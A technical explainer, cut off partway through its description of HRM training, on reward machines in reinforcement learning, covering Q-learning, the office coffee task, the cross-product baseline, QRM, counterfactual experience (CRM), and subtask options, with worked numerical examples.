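# Reward machines in reinforcement learning through counterfactual experience and subtask options

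## Reinforcement learning with a task written as a state machine

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, usually without access to the rule that produces it. A reward machine gives the agent that rule as a small finite-state machine, a diagram of a few nodes joined by arrows, which tracks progress through the task and determines the reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen, Valenzano and McIlraith, mostly at the University of Toronto, introduced the idea in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The practical question is how much less experience an agent needs when it has access to the rule. Harder questions are what people can then see of the agent's subgoals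 and which bad habits the extra structure encourages.

### States, actions and Q-values

Reinforcement learning usually models an agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability p(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent tries to learn a good policy without knowing p or r in advance.

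The agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the fourth step is worth 0.9³, or 0.729, at the start.

The Q-value of a state and an action is the discounted sum the agent can expect if it takes that action there and follows its policy afterwards. Anyone who has the Q-values of the best policy also has the best policy, since it consists of taking the action with the highest Q-value in every state. Q-learning estimates those values from experience. After a step from s to s′ that paid r, it makes this correction:

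Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in square brackets is the new estimate minus the old one, and the learning rate α sets what fraction of this difference is added to the old estimate. If s′ ends the episode, the new estimate is just r, since no future reward follows. During learning, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. In the tabular case, where each state-action pair has its own table entry, the estimates converge to the optimal values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

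The Q-learning update uses the value of the best action in s′, whatever the agent actually does there, and nearly everything that follows depends on this. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, contrasts this with on-policy methods, which use the action the agent actually took next and so learn the value of its own behaviour, including its random actions. The Q-learning update needs only the state, the action, the reward and the next state, so it doesn't matter who chose the action or why. Learning about one policy from experience that another policy generated is called off-policy learning. It is the reason that, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, Q-learning can use old data, demonstrations or "any source of experience".

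DQN, short for deep Q-network, extends the method beyond small tables by replacing the table with a neural network that estimates Q-values. It trains the network on random batches drawn from a replay buffer, which is a store of past transitions. DDPG, or deep deterministic policy gradient, adds a second network that outputs the action itself, so it can handle continuous actions such as the force on a robot's joint. Both remain off-policy, but DQN lacks the tabular guarantee of reaching an optimal policy.

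### The office and the coffee

The running example in this literature is a toy office. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a grid 12 cells wide and 9 high. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and always moves in the direction it chooses unless a wall blocks it, in which case it stays put. The grid has places to pick up coffee, a place to pick up mail, an office where the agent delivers things, decorations that break if the agent steps on them, and four marked cells called A, B, C and D.

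The coffee task is to fetch coffee and take it to the office without breaking a decoration. Its reward machine has two working nodes, u₀ and u₁, plus terminal nodes where the episode ends. The machine starts in u₀, which stands for "no coffee yet". Three arrows leave it:

- If the agent reaches coffee and no decoration breaks, the machine moves to u₁ and pays 0.
- If a decoration breaks, the machine moves to a terminal node and pays 0.
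- If neither happens, the machine stays in u₀ and pays 0.

Node u₁ stands for "has coffee", and its arrows follow the same pattern. Reaching the office with the decorations intact leads to a terminal node and gives a reward of 1, the only nonzero reward in the diagram. Breaking a decoration again ends the episode with a reward of 0, and any other step keeps the machine in u₁, also with a reward of 0. The only penalty for breaking a decoration is therefore losing the chance to earn the 1. Other versions of the office are harsher. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025), for example, ends the episode with a reward of −100 when the agent hits a decoration.

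The general definition comes from Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, a longer paper that tidied up the 2018 version and appeared in a journal in 2022. Fix a set P of propositions, each naming a high-level event such as "at coffee" or "at the office". A reward machine is then a tuple (U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ):

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one where the machine starts.
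- F is a set of terminal states, separate from U. It may be empty, for a task that never ends.
- δᵤ is the state-transition function. It takes the current machine state and the set of events that are true now, and returns the next machine state.
- δᵣ is the state-reward function. It takes the current machine state and returns a whole reward function over s, a and s′.

That last item outputs a function rather than a number so that the reward can depend on details that the events leave out. In one of the group's robot tasks, for instance, the machine subtracts a small penalty that grows with the force on the joints. Tasks that don't need this, such as the coffee task, can use a simple reward machine, in which δᵣ takes the machine state and the current events and returns a number. That number can be something other than 0 or 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), for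 example, uses an office task that gives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for successive subtasks done in the right order.

The labelling function L connects the grid's coordinates to the diagram's events. Given a step (s, a, s′), L returns the set of propositions that the step made true. For example, Parac and colleagues have a coffee station at cell (3, 6), so for a move left from cell (4, 6) to cell (3, 6), L returns the set containing only "coffee". The definitions assume that L is always right, although real sensors are not.

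From here on, *environment state* means s, what the agent observes of the world, and *machine state* means u, the current node of the reward machine.

### Why position alone is not enough

Parac and colleagues give a short successful episode, which we can follow alongside the running machine. The agent starts at (4, 6), the coffee is one cell to the left, and the office is at (4, 4).

| Step | s before | Action | s after | Events | u before | u after | Reward |
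|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 6) | left | (3, 6) | coffee | u₀ | u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 6) | right | (4, 6) | none | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | (4, 6) | down | (4, 5) | none | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | (4, 5) | down | (4, 4) | office | u₁ | terminal | 1 |

At step 4, moving down from (4, 5) into the office gives a reward of 1. An agent that skipped the coffee and walked straight down from its starting cell would make the same move between the same cells and get 0. No function of s, a and s′ can return both numbers, so the reward depends on history. Such a reward is called non-Markovian. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) credits a 1996 paper by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove with the first study of these rewards.

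The agent also has a problem choosing its moves, separate from the problem of tracking reward. It stands on (4, 6) twice, and the correct move is left the first time and down the second. A policy that depends only on the cell has to treat both visits the same way.

Adding the machine state removes both difficulties. Going down at (4, 5) gives a reward of 1 when the machine is in u₁ and 0 when it is in u₀, and these are now two different situations. The next pair (s′, u′) depends only on the current pair (s, u) and the action a, because the environment draws s′ from p(s′|s, a) and u′ is then δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)). The pairs are therefore the states of an ordinary Markov decision process, known as the cross-product of environment states and machine states. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy has the same expected return in the cross-product as in the original task with its machine.

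The machine state is a very small memory. Parac and colleagues also describe it as a memory, and it fits the general picture in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) of an agent that keeps an internal state and updates it after each observation. Here, a person has written the update rule. A reward machine can express any reward that depends on history only through which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches, so it can represent sequences, loops and conditions but not an unbounded count.

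A designer could get the same effect by enlarging s. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does this in its office environment, where the observation includes the agent's position, whether it is holding coffee, whether it is holding mail, and its progress through the rooms. For one small task, the two approaches track much the same information. But the agent has to discover what a "holding coffee" flag means, whereas a reward machine also specifies which events change u and the reward for each change.

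### Someone has to program the reward

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the reward function and has to learn about both by acting. In their 2018 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues accepted this assumption for the transition probabilities but questioned it for the reward function. People may well not know how the world responds to an action. But an artificial agent has no inborn sense of reward, so someone has to program the reward function, even for a robot in the physical world, and can choose whether to show that program to the agent.

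McIlraith's 2021 talk, *Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, made the point with a dozen lines of code for a different office task, visiting A, B, C and D in order. The code keeps a global variable, `count`, which starts at 0 and goes up by one as the agent reaches A, then B, then C. When the agent reaches D with `count` at 3, the function resets the variable and returns 1. On every other call it returns 0. An ordinary agent can call this function at every step, but it receives only zeros and an occasional 1, and can't see the variable that would explain them. Drawn as a reward machine, the same program is a ring of four nodes, one for each value of `count`, with one arrow for each letter.

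The argument is persuasive, but it applies only to tasks whose reward someone wrote as explicit rules over events that a detector can identify. People can also train agents by demonstrating the task, approving or disapproving of the agent's behavior, or saying which of two attempts they prefer. These methods do not supply a state machine unless someone writes one separately. Toro Icarte and colleagues discuss these alternatives and note that they are substitutes for a task specification.

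### The cross-product baseline

The simplest way to use a reward machine is to run ordinary reinforcement learning on the pairs (s, u). This is the cross-product baseline, against which other methods are compared. In tabular form, it is Q-learning with one extra index. The agent uses Q(s, u, a) to choose an action, takes it, observes s′, and uses the labelling function to determine which events occurred. The machine supplies the reward r and the next machine state u′. The agent then moves Q(s, u, a) toward r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′) and continues from (s′, u′).

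The baseline works with any learning algorithm, and it converges on optimal policies if that algorithm does so in ordinary problems. But it needs a lot of experience, because each step in the environment corrects only one table entry and the table grows with the number of nodes in the machine. The office has 108 cells and four actions, so a table over position alone has 432 entries. The coffee machine doubles that to 864, and the four-node patrol machine would make it 1,728.

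Reward information also spreads slowly through the table. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the agent keeps repeating the four-step episode above. The first run changes only one estimate, raising "down" at (4, 5) with coffee to 0.5. The second run raises "down" at (4, 6) with coffee to 0.225. The estimate for the first move toward the coffee doesn't rise above 0 until the fourth run, when it reaches about 0.05. This example is optimistic, because an untrained agent has to reach the coffee and then the office by chance before there is any reward to pass back.

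Plain Q-learning backs up values slowly like this on any task with rare rewards, but the baseline also discards information about other machine states. Early in training, the agent often enters the office without coffee. When it steps down from (4, 5) in machine state u₀, the baseline correctly records that the move earned nothing in u₀, but it records nothing about u₁. The labelling function has just returned "office", and the diagram shows that this event in u₁ gives a reward of 1 and finishes the task. This is enough to work out that the same move would have succeeded with coffee. Because the baseline doesn't use this information, the agent has to return to the same cell with coffee and make the move again to learn that it succeeds.

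The loss arises because the baseline uses u only as a label to distinguish situations, and evaluates δᵤ and δᵣ only for the agent's current machine state. The agent can also evaluate both functions for every other machine state without taking more environment steps. QRM and its successor CRM do this to learn about all the machine states from each step, and HRM trains the agent on subtasks taken directly from the arrows of the diagram.

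## How one step of experience updates every machine state

QRM grew out of LPOPL, an algorithm that did not use reward machines. *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPOPL, short for LTL progression for off-policy learning, for tasks written in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL is a formal language that adds operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until" to ordinary true-or-false logic. LPOPL learns many subtasks in parallel from the same steps of experience, and QRM and CRM both inherit this scheme.

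### LPOPL: subtasks as leftover formulas

Progression rewrites a formula after each step so that only the unfinished part remains. For example, once the agent has coffee, progression turns the task "eventually get coffee, and then eventually reach the office" into "eventually reach the office". The remaining formula records how far the task has got, just as machine state u₁ does in the coffee machine.

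Before training starts, LPOPL progresses every task through every possible combination of events, and repeats this until no new formulas appear. The paper's example has two tasks, "b, then c" and "d, then c". Both leave "eventually c" behind, so the list has three formulas, and the agent keeps a separate Q-function for each one. It picks its actions with the Q-function of whichever formula is current, but after every step it updates all three:

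- If the step makes c true and leaves b and d false, the function for "eventually c" receives a reward of 1, because the step would have completed that task. The other two functions receive 0.
- If the step makes b true and c false, the function for "b, then c" receives a reward of 0 plus the discounted best value from the function for "eventually c". Estimates for the short task therefore feed into the longer one.

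Toro Icarte and colleagues tested LPOPL on ten crafting tasks in a Minecraft-like grid. LPOPL had to train 27 Q-functions this way, while a competing hierarchical method trained 8 subtask policies, yet the two improved at a similar rate early on. The number of leftover formulas can grow exponentially with the length of the task formula. The researchers did not run into this growth in practice, and suggest updating only a sample of the Q-functions at each step if it happens.

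LPOPL handles only tasks that finish, and it gives a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, so it cannot express an endless patrol or an office task that gives different rewards for different subtasks. Reward machines removed both restrictions and kept LPOPL's learning scheme.

### QRM: one Q-function per machine state

QRM puts machine states where LPOPL had leftover formulas. The agent keeps a Q-function Q[u] for each machine state u and acts on the one that matches the current machine state. After each step (s, a, s′), it makes this correction for every u:

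Q[u](s, a) ← Q[u](s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q[u′](s′, a′) − Q[u](s, a) )

Here δᵤ takes u and the events of the step and returns u′, the machine state that would have come next, and δᵣ gives the reward r for u. The maximum comes from the Q-function of u′, so the separate Q-functions are linked in the same way as the nodes of the diagram.

The loop can also run over several tasks at once. In their 2018 paper on reward machines, Toro Icarte and colleagues use three office tasks: delivering coffee, patrolling A to D, and delivering coffee and mail. Their machines have 4, 4 and 5 nodes, including those where the task is over, so there are 13 Q-functions. If an agent on patrol walks into the office, the step doesn't advance the patrol, but it improves the agent's estimates for both delivery tasks. All the experiments in that paper trained on several tasks together, and Toro Icarte and colleagues later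 wrote that this had given people the false impression that QRM needs several tasks. Even with the coffee machine alone, an agent in one working node can learn about the other.

### CRM: the same idea as extra data

CRM moves the trick out of the update rule and into the data. It has a single function Q(s, u, a) over the cross-product, exactly like the baseline. After each real step it builds a set of transitions, one for each machine state ū in U:

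{ (s, ū, a, r̄, s′, ū′) : ū ∈ U }, with r̄ = δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′) and ū′ = δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′))

Every transition in the set has the same s, a and s′, and only the reward machine's part changes. One value of ū is the actual machine state, so the set includes the real transition, and the rest are counterfactual experience. Each step yields two transitions with the reward machine for the coffee task and four with the one for the four-node patrol.

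The tabular algorithm runs as follows:

1. Give every entry Q(s, u, a) a starting value.
2. Begin an episode with the machine in u₀ and the environment in its initial state.
3. Choose an action a using the estimates for the actual pair (s, u), usually the best one and occasionally a random one.
4. Take the action and observe s′.
5. Compute the actual reward r and the actual next machine state u′.
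6. Build the set of transitions for all ū.
7. For each transition in the set, check whether s′ is terminal in the environment or ū′ is terminal in the machine. If either is true, move Q(s, ū, a) toward r̄ alone. Otherwise move it toward r̄ + γ max Q(s′, ū′, a′).
8. Replace s with s′ and u with u′. Go back to item 3 unless the actual environment state or the actual machine state is terminal.

Building the set and looping over it are the only additions to the cross-product baseline, two lines in the authors' pseudocode.

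Item 7 checks whether the counterfactual next state ū′ is terminal, while item 8 ends the episode based on the real next state, so the two can disagree. If the agent enters the office without coffee, the step would have finished the task for ū = u₁, so the target is the reward of 1 with no future value added. The real machine is still in u₀, and the episode continues. If the agent enters the office with coffee, the real episode ends, but the task is unfinished for ū = u₀, where the agent has no coffee. The target for u₀ is therefore 0 plus the discounted best value of being in the office in u₀, even though this agent will never act from there. A version with a replay buffer must store a separate end-of-task flag for each synthetic transition, because copying the flag from the real step would give the wrong target in both cases.

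Breaking a decoration ends the task from either machine state, u₀ or u₁. In their grid experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues started every estimate at 2, higher than any achievable return in the coffee task, to encourage the agent to try new actions. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step onto a decoration lowers the estimate for that move from 2 to 1 in both states. The baseline would have to break a decoration once without coffee and once with it to make both updates.

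### The office example in numbers

This example uses the same layout as the earlier four-step episode, again with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and every estimate starting at 0. This time the agent has not found the coffee and is wandering in machine state u₀.

The agent steps down from (4, 5) into the office, and the labelling function returns "office". For u₀, the machine stays in the same state and gives a reward of 0. The best value in the next cell is also 0, so the estimate stays at 0. For u₁, the same event gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, so the new estimate is 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5.

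Later, still without coffee, the agent steps down from (4, 6) to (4, 5). No events occur, so neither machine state changes and each gives a reward of 0. For u₀, the target is again 0. For u₁, the best value at (4, 5) is now 0.5, so the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the value of "down" at (4, 6) rises to 0.225. If the agent next walks into (4, 6) from another cell, the value of that move for u₁ becomes half of 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.101.

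| Move, made without coffee | Events | New estimate for u₀ | New estimate for u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) down to (4, 4) | office | 0 | 0.5 |
| (4, 6) down to (4, 5) | none | 0 | 0.225 |
| a neighbouring cell into (4, 6) | none | 0 | 0.101 |

The right-hand column is the start of a route to the office for an agent carrying coffee, although no agent has carried any yet. We can fill in this column because moving between cells works the same way with or without coffee, and because the reward for "office" in u₁ is 1 in the diagram.

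The route still has a gap at the coffee cell, (3, 6). The agent has never stepped off that cell when it first reaches the coffee, so all four estimates there are 0 and it has to guess. If it guesses the move back to (4, 6), "down" has the highest estimate for an agent with coffee, both there and at (4, 5). It then walks straight into the office on its first attempt, unless it makes a random exploratory move. The estimate for the guessed move becomes 0.101. On the second coffee run, the estimate for the first move toward the coffee rises to about 0.05, which the baseline reached on its fourth run.

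The u₀ column stays at 0 throughout the table. CRM does not help the agent find the coffee, because until then the agent chooses its actions with the u₀ estimates, which give it no direction. But CRM does let the agent learn more from the steps it takes while wandering.

### Why the synthetic transitions are valid data

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair. Their two-line proof relies on Watkins and Dayan's 1992 convergence proof for Q-learning.

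Each Q-learning correction uses a single sampled next state. The estimates end up right because, over many visits, the next states turn up as often as the environment's probabilities dictate. Synthetic data could easily spoil this. If it contained too many lucky outcomes, for instance, the estimates would come out too high. In CRM it can't, because the environment draws s′ from p(s′|s, a), and the machine state does not appear in that expression. Once s′ is fixed, the next machine state follows with certainty. So for every ū,

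p(⟨s′, ū′⟩ | ⟨s, ū⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a), where ū′ = δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′))

If the floor at (4, 5) is slippery and one attempt in five to go down sends the agent sideways, that rate is the same whether or not the machine is in u₁. In a hundred attempts without coffee, about eighty of the synthetic transitions for u₁ will end in a delivery, the same proportion as in a hundred real attempts with coffee. The synthetic transitions from one step share the same s′, so their errors are correlated, but the proof only requires the samples for each entry to be unbiased.

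CRM also makes the condition about visits easier to meet, because trying an action in a cell in any one machine state updates the entries for that cell and action in every machine state. The baseline has to try the action in each machine state separately. The standard theorem also requires a learning rate that shrinks over time. A fixed rate such as 0.5 works in the office, where moves always have the same result, but on the slippery floor the estimates would keep fluctuating.

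For QRM, Toro Icarte and colleagues prove the same result differently. They note that each QRM update is identical to an ordinary Q-learning update on the cross-product for that task, and that occasional random actions keep the agent trying every action. The guarantee covers every task in the list at once. Both theorems describe the limit of infinite training, and neither shows how much experience is saved. Calculating that requires separate theory.

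Other papers use the same reasoning. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023), which adds counters to the machine, adapts the proof by including the counter values in the state. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) lists three conditions that must hold for one step to update every machine state: the reward depends only on the machine state, the available actions depend only on the environment state, and all the randomness is in the environment. These conditions are easy to violate by accident. For example, if having coffee unlocked a new "pour" action, a step that used it would produce a synthetic transition in which an agent without coffee pours some.

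### One large network or many small ones

In the tabular case, QRM and CRM are the same algorithm. Splitting CRM's table Q(s, u, a) by machine state u gives QRM's separate Q-functions, and both algorithms make the same updates.

With neural networks, QRM and CRM differ because QRM needs one network per machine state, while CRM needs a single network that takes the machine state as an extra input. Toro Icarte and colleagues compared them in the water world, a box of bouncing coloured balls that the agent has to touch in a given order. The two performed about equally well, but only after they gave CRM a much bigger network. Each QRM network had 6 hidden layers of 64 units, and CRM's had 3 layers of 1,024. Counting only the weights between hidden layers, each QRM network had about 20,000 and CRM's had 2.1 million, so QRM would need around a hundred machine states to use as many weights as CRM.

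One plausible reason for the difference is that a single network has to represent every subtask with the same weights. It can reuse what it learns about ball positions, but an update for one machine state may also disturb the estimates for another. Separate networks avoid this, but each has to learn about ball positions on its own. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues worried that training a subtask's network on experience from other tasks might make learning unstable, but they saw no sign of instability in the water world. They left the trade-off between the two designs for future work.

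CRM was preferred over QRM mainly because it is easier to implement. To add it to DQN or DDPG, a programmer includes the machine state in each transition and stores |U| transitions per step in the replay buffer instead of one. The learning algorithm doesn't change. In the authors' experiments, the buffer and the training batches also grew by a factor of |U|, so saving environment steps requires more computing time. QRM needs custom code to pass values between its networks, and the authors reported no QRM results on their robot tasks because they could not see how to combine it with DDPG.

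### Where the extra transitions add little

CRM depends on off-policy learning. On-policy methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), widely used for robots and language models, assume that their training data comes from the current policy. Synthetic transitions break this assumption. The agent chose a because the machine was in u. If the machine had been in ū, the same policy might almost never have chosen a, and the agent might never have been in that part of the building.

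Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, turn each on-policy run into several by tracing other paths through an automaton built from an LTL formula. They report gains with both policy-gradient learners and Q-learning. But they describe the replayed runs as off-policy data, so a policy-gradient learner can't treat them as fresh samples from its current policy.

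CRM also wastes updates by pairing every s with every ū, including pairs that never occur. The waste is small in the office, where an agent that walks onto the coffee cell always leaves it in u₁, so updates for that cell in u₀ are wasted unless an episode starts there. The table-setting task of Shah and colleagues has far more impossible pairs. The human demonstrations their robot learned from left the intended task uncertain, so its specification was a weighted mixture of 25 formulas, which compiled into a machine with 3,025 states. The environment state records which of eight objects are in place, giving 256 possibilities and 774,400 pairs. Many of these are impossible, such as a machine state in which the bowl has yet to be placed paired with a table where it is already in position. Shah and colleagues removed machine states that no sequence of events can reach, which cut 12 states to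 5 in a small illustration, but a reachable machine state can still belong to an impossible pair. Even so, the agent that updated all the machine states learned faster than the one that didn't, and its results varied less from run to run.

CRM helps most when the environment state does not already contain the progress that the machine records. If the observation includes a "holding coffee" flag, the flag is off while the agent walks about without coffee, so CRM updates u₁ with the flag off, a combination that never arises in a real episode. These updates do no harm in a table, but they take the place of useful ones, and the entries for u₁ with the flag on stay at 0 until the agent actually carries coffee. A neural network might carry some of the learning over to those entries, but this is not guaranteed. A similar problem arises if carrying the cup slows the robot down. The proof fails if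 s leaves out the cup, because the machine state then affects the environment. Including the cup in s makes the proof hold but removes most of the benefit.

CRM can also help less when the agent can't reach the rewarded location before the machine is in the state that rewards it. Toro Icarte and colleagues built two tasks to show this with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves along a line. In one task, the runner shuttles between points A and B and earns 1,000 for each lap. If it drifts back to A when it should be heading for B, the step still shows how to reach A, and CRM credits it to the machine state where A is the target. In the other task, the runner passes B, C, D and E and earns 1,000 on reaching F. The runner has to pass the other points to reach F, so the machine is in its last state before the task ends by then. The real transition already contains the reward,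 and no synthetic transition can bring it sooner. CRM helped in some runs of this task but not reliably.

### Hindsight replay and CoDA

Earlier work had already used relabelling to learn from failed attempts. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) studied agents that have to reach a goal that changes from episode to episode, such as pushing a box to a given spot on a table. The policy takes the goal as an input. After each episode, the agent stores the transitions twice, once with the original goal and once with a different one, for example the spot where the box ended up. The agent can then learn how to reach that spot from an attempt that missed its original target.

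The simplest test in "Hindsight Experience Replay" is a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the row matches a random target. When the row is long, an ordinary learner almost never gets any other reward. DQN alone could solve the task with up to 13 bits, and with hindsight replay it could solve it with up to 50.

The justification is the same as CRM's, with the goal in place of the machine state: the goal affects what the agent does, but not how the environment responds. Both methods need an off-policy learner for the same reason. They differ in what they relabel and in how they choose the new labels:

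- A goal usually stays fixed for the whole episode, whereas a machine state changes as events happen. Reward machines can therefore express "touch red, then green, and nothing else in between" or an endless patrol, neither of which hindsight replay can express with goal states.
- Hindsight replay picks a goal that the agent did reach, so every episode is a success at something. CRM only has the machine states that the designer drew. If the agent never enters the office, no relabelling will produce a delivery.
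- Hindsight replay can generalise to goals it has never trained on, because a network can interpolate between nearby positions. Toro Icarte and colleagues did not know how to get the same behaviour for unseen reward machines.

Choosing the label after seeing the outcome also biases the data. Suppose a puck sometimes bounces off a bump and lands in a corner. If the agent relabels that shot with the corner as its goal, its data for "aim for the corner" will contain too many lucky bounces. CRM avoids this problem because it uses every machine state for every step, whatever the outcome, and its convergence proof depends on this.

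Toro Icarte and colleagues suggested combining CRM with hindsight replay, and Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) have since done so in *Do It for HER*. The obstacle was that the labelling function outputs only a label such as "at the box", without the coordinates, so hindsight replay has no goal to change. Olivieri and colleagues instead write the condition as a formula over the robot's own variables, for example that its squared distance from a given point is below a threshold and that the object weighs less than 10. The goal's coordinates then appear as constants in the formula, which hindsight replay can change. In continuous-control tasks with complex goals, the combination improved on CRM alone.

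Counterfactual data augmentation (CoDA) goes further than CRM by creating new physical situations. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) relies on the fact that objects often don't affect each other for a while. If two billiard balls are far apart in two recorded transitions, CoDA can combine the first ball's motion from one recording with the second ball's motion from the other to create a transition that never happened. With n recordings and m independent parts, there are nᵐ possible combinations. CRM's gain is much smaller, a factor of |U|, but CRM doesn't need to determine whether two objects are about to collide. CoDA does, and Pitis et al. trained a network to predict this. A wrong prediction produces a transition that the physics would not allow.

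Pitis and colleagues treat hindsight replay and QRM as special cases of their method in which the independent part is the goal. QRM does not match this description exactly, because the goal in their diagram stays the same from one step to the next, while a machine state changes with events. However, s′ still does not depend on u, which is the independence that matters. They also warn that counterfactual data changes the mix of situations in the training set, which off-policy learners can usually handle. CRM gives every machine state the same number of transitions, so a single network uses part of its capacity on states that the agent will rarely be in.

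### What "counterfactual" means here

In causal inference, a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Pitis and colleagues use the usual tool, a structural causal model, which has an equation for each variable and a noise term for everything the equations leave out. To answer a counterfactual question, an analyst keeps the noise as it was in that case, sets one variable to a new value by intervention, and recomputes the variables that depend on it. The usual difficulty is that nobody knows the equations or the noise.

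CRM answers a question of this form, but an unusually easy one. It changes the machine state, which within the step affects only the next machine state and the reward. The designer wrote the functions for both, and they contain no noise. The answer is therefore exact if the machine and the labelling function are correct, and CRM needs no model of the environment to compute it.

If the agent moved down from (4, 5), CRM can work out what the same move would have earned with coffee, but not what would have happened if the agent had moved left. That depends on where the walls are, and only the environment can supply that information. CRM also doesn't predict what the agent would have done with coffee. An agent in u₁ might well have picked another action at (4, 5), or taken a route that never came near that cell. CRM keeps the action and changes the machine state for a single step, and Q-learning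 combines these steps into estimates for a whole route.

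## How subtask options are read off the machine and trained

A CRM agent chooses every move separately, even in a task with obvious stages. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent also picks a subtask, such as fetching the coffee, and follows a policy for that subtask until it ends. A person usually has to decide what the subtasks are, but HRM (hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines), which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in the same paper as CRM, takes them from the arrows in the reward machine's diagram. HRM trains the policies for all the subtasks at once on counterfactual experience.

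### Options

HRM builds on a framework from the 1990s. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option as a course of action with three parts:

- The initiation set contains the states where the agent may start the option.
- The policy chooses actions while the option is running.
- The termination condition gives the probability of stopping in each state.

Opening a door is one example of an option. The agent can start this option only where there is a door, the policy has the agent reach for the knob and turn it, and the option ends once the door is open. An ordinary action is also an option, one that always lasts one step. A higher-level policy chooses among the options, and chooses again each time one ends.

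Sutton and colleagues showed the benefit of options in a grid of four connected rooms. They supplied eight ready-made options, each of which took the agent from anywhere in a room to one of the room's two exits. They computed the value of every cell by sweeping repeatedly over the grid. Correct values spread outward from the goal by one cell per sweep with single moves, but by a whole room per sweep with the options, so two sweeps covered the grid.

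That goal was itself an exit. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the eight options alone could no longer solve the task reliably, because none of them had that cell as its target, and the agent needed the single moves as well. HRM avoids this mismatch in tasks like coffee delivery, where the reward comes from following an arrow and every arrow is the target of an option.

### One option for each pair of connected nodes

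The coffee-and-mail task is to bring both items to the office, collecting them in either order. Its machine has four working nodes: u₀ for an agent with nothing, u₁ for coffee only, u₂ for mail only and u₃ for both. Five arrows connect different nodes:

- Coffee moves the machine from u₀ to u₁, and mail moves it from u₀ to u₂.
- Mail moves it from u₁ to u₃, and coffee moves it from u₂ to u₃.
- The office moves it from u₃ to the terminal node and pays 1, the only nonzero reward.

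Each working node also has a self-loop, an arrow back to itself, for steps that make no progress. HRM creates one option for each pair of connected nodes, so this machine has nine options, five that change the machine state and four for the self-loops. The option u → v starts in u and aims for v.

The agent can start the option u → v in any cell, provided the machine is in u. The option stops when the machine leaves u, even if it moves to a state other than v, or when the episode ends. The machine state is always u while the option runs, so the option's policy needs only the environment state s.

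If several events lead from u to v, they share an option, which matters when a designer draws the terminal nodes. In the coffee task, u₁ has one arrow for reaching the office and another for breaking a decoration. If both arrows led to the same terminal node, HRM would create a single option for them and treat a broken decoration as a success.

The high-level policy takes both s and u as input and chooses among the options that start in u. When the agent is carrying nothing, it can go for the coffee or the mail, and it can learn to prefer whichever is closer. Some earlier methods did not allow this choice. Policy sketches, for instance, describe a task as a fixed sequence of subgoals, so the designer would have to decide in advance which item comes first.

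### What each option earns

Four of the five arrows between different nodes pay 0, so the machine's own reward would give most options nothing to learn from. HRM therefore adds a bonus r⁺ for reaching the target and an adjustment r⁻, normally zero or negative, for ending up somewhere else. If r is the reward that the machine gives in u for a step, the option u → v receives:

- r + r⁺ if the step moves the machine from u to v
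- r + r⁻ if the step moves the machine from u to any other node
- r if the machine stays in u

Self-loop options always receive only r. In the grid experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues set r⁺ to 1 and r⁻ to 0, so an option that reaches the wrong machine state misses the bonus but receives no added penalty.

The size of the bonus r⁺ matters when the machine also gives a reward for staying in the same state. Suppose each step in u gave a reward of 1, with γ = 0.9. Staying forever would be worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so an option with r⁺ = 1 would learn never to leave.

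The printed formula for r⁻ also covers steps where the machine stays in u, but the text limits it to transitions to a state other than the option's target. The released code (*rm_environment.py*) agrees with the text, except that it also applies r⁻ when the environment ends the episode before the option succeeds. With r⁻ set to 0, these differences don't change the results.

### The two updates

HRM keeps a table Q[u→v](s, a) for each option and a high-level table H(s, u, v) for the value of choosing that option. Training runs as follows:

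1. If no option is running, choose one that starts in the current machine state u. Usually take the one with the highest value in H, and occasionally a random one. Record the current environment state as s₀.
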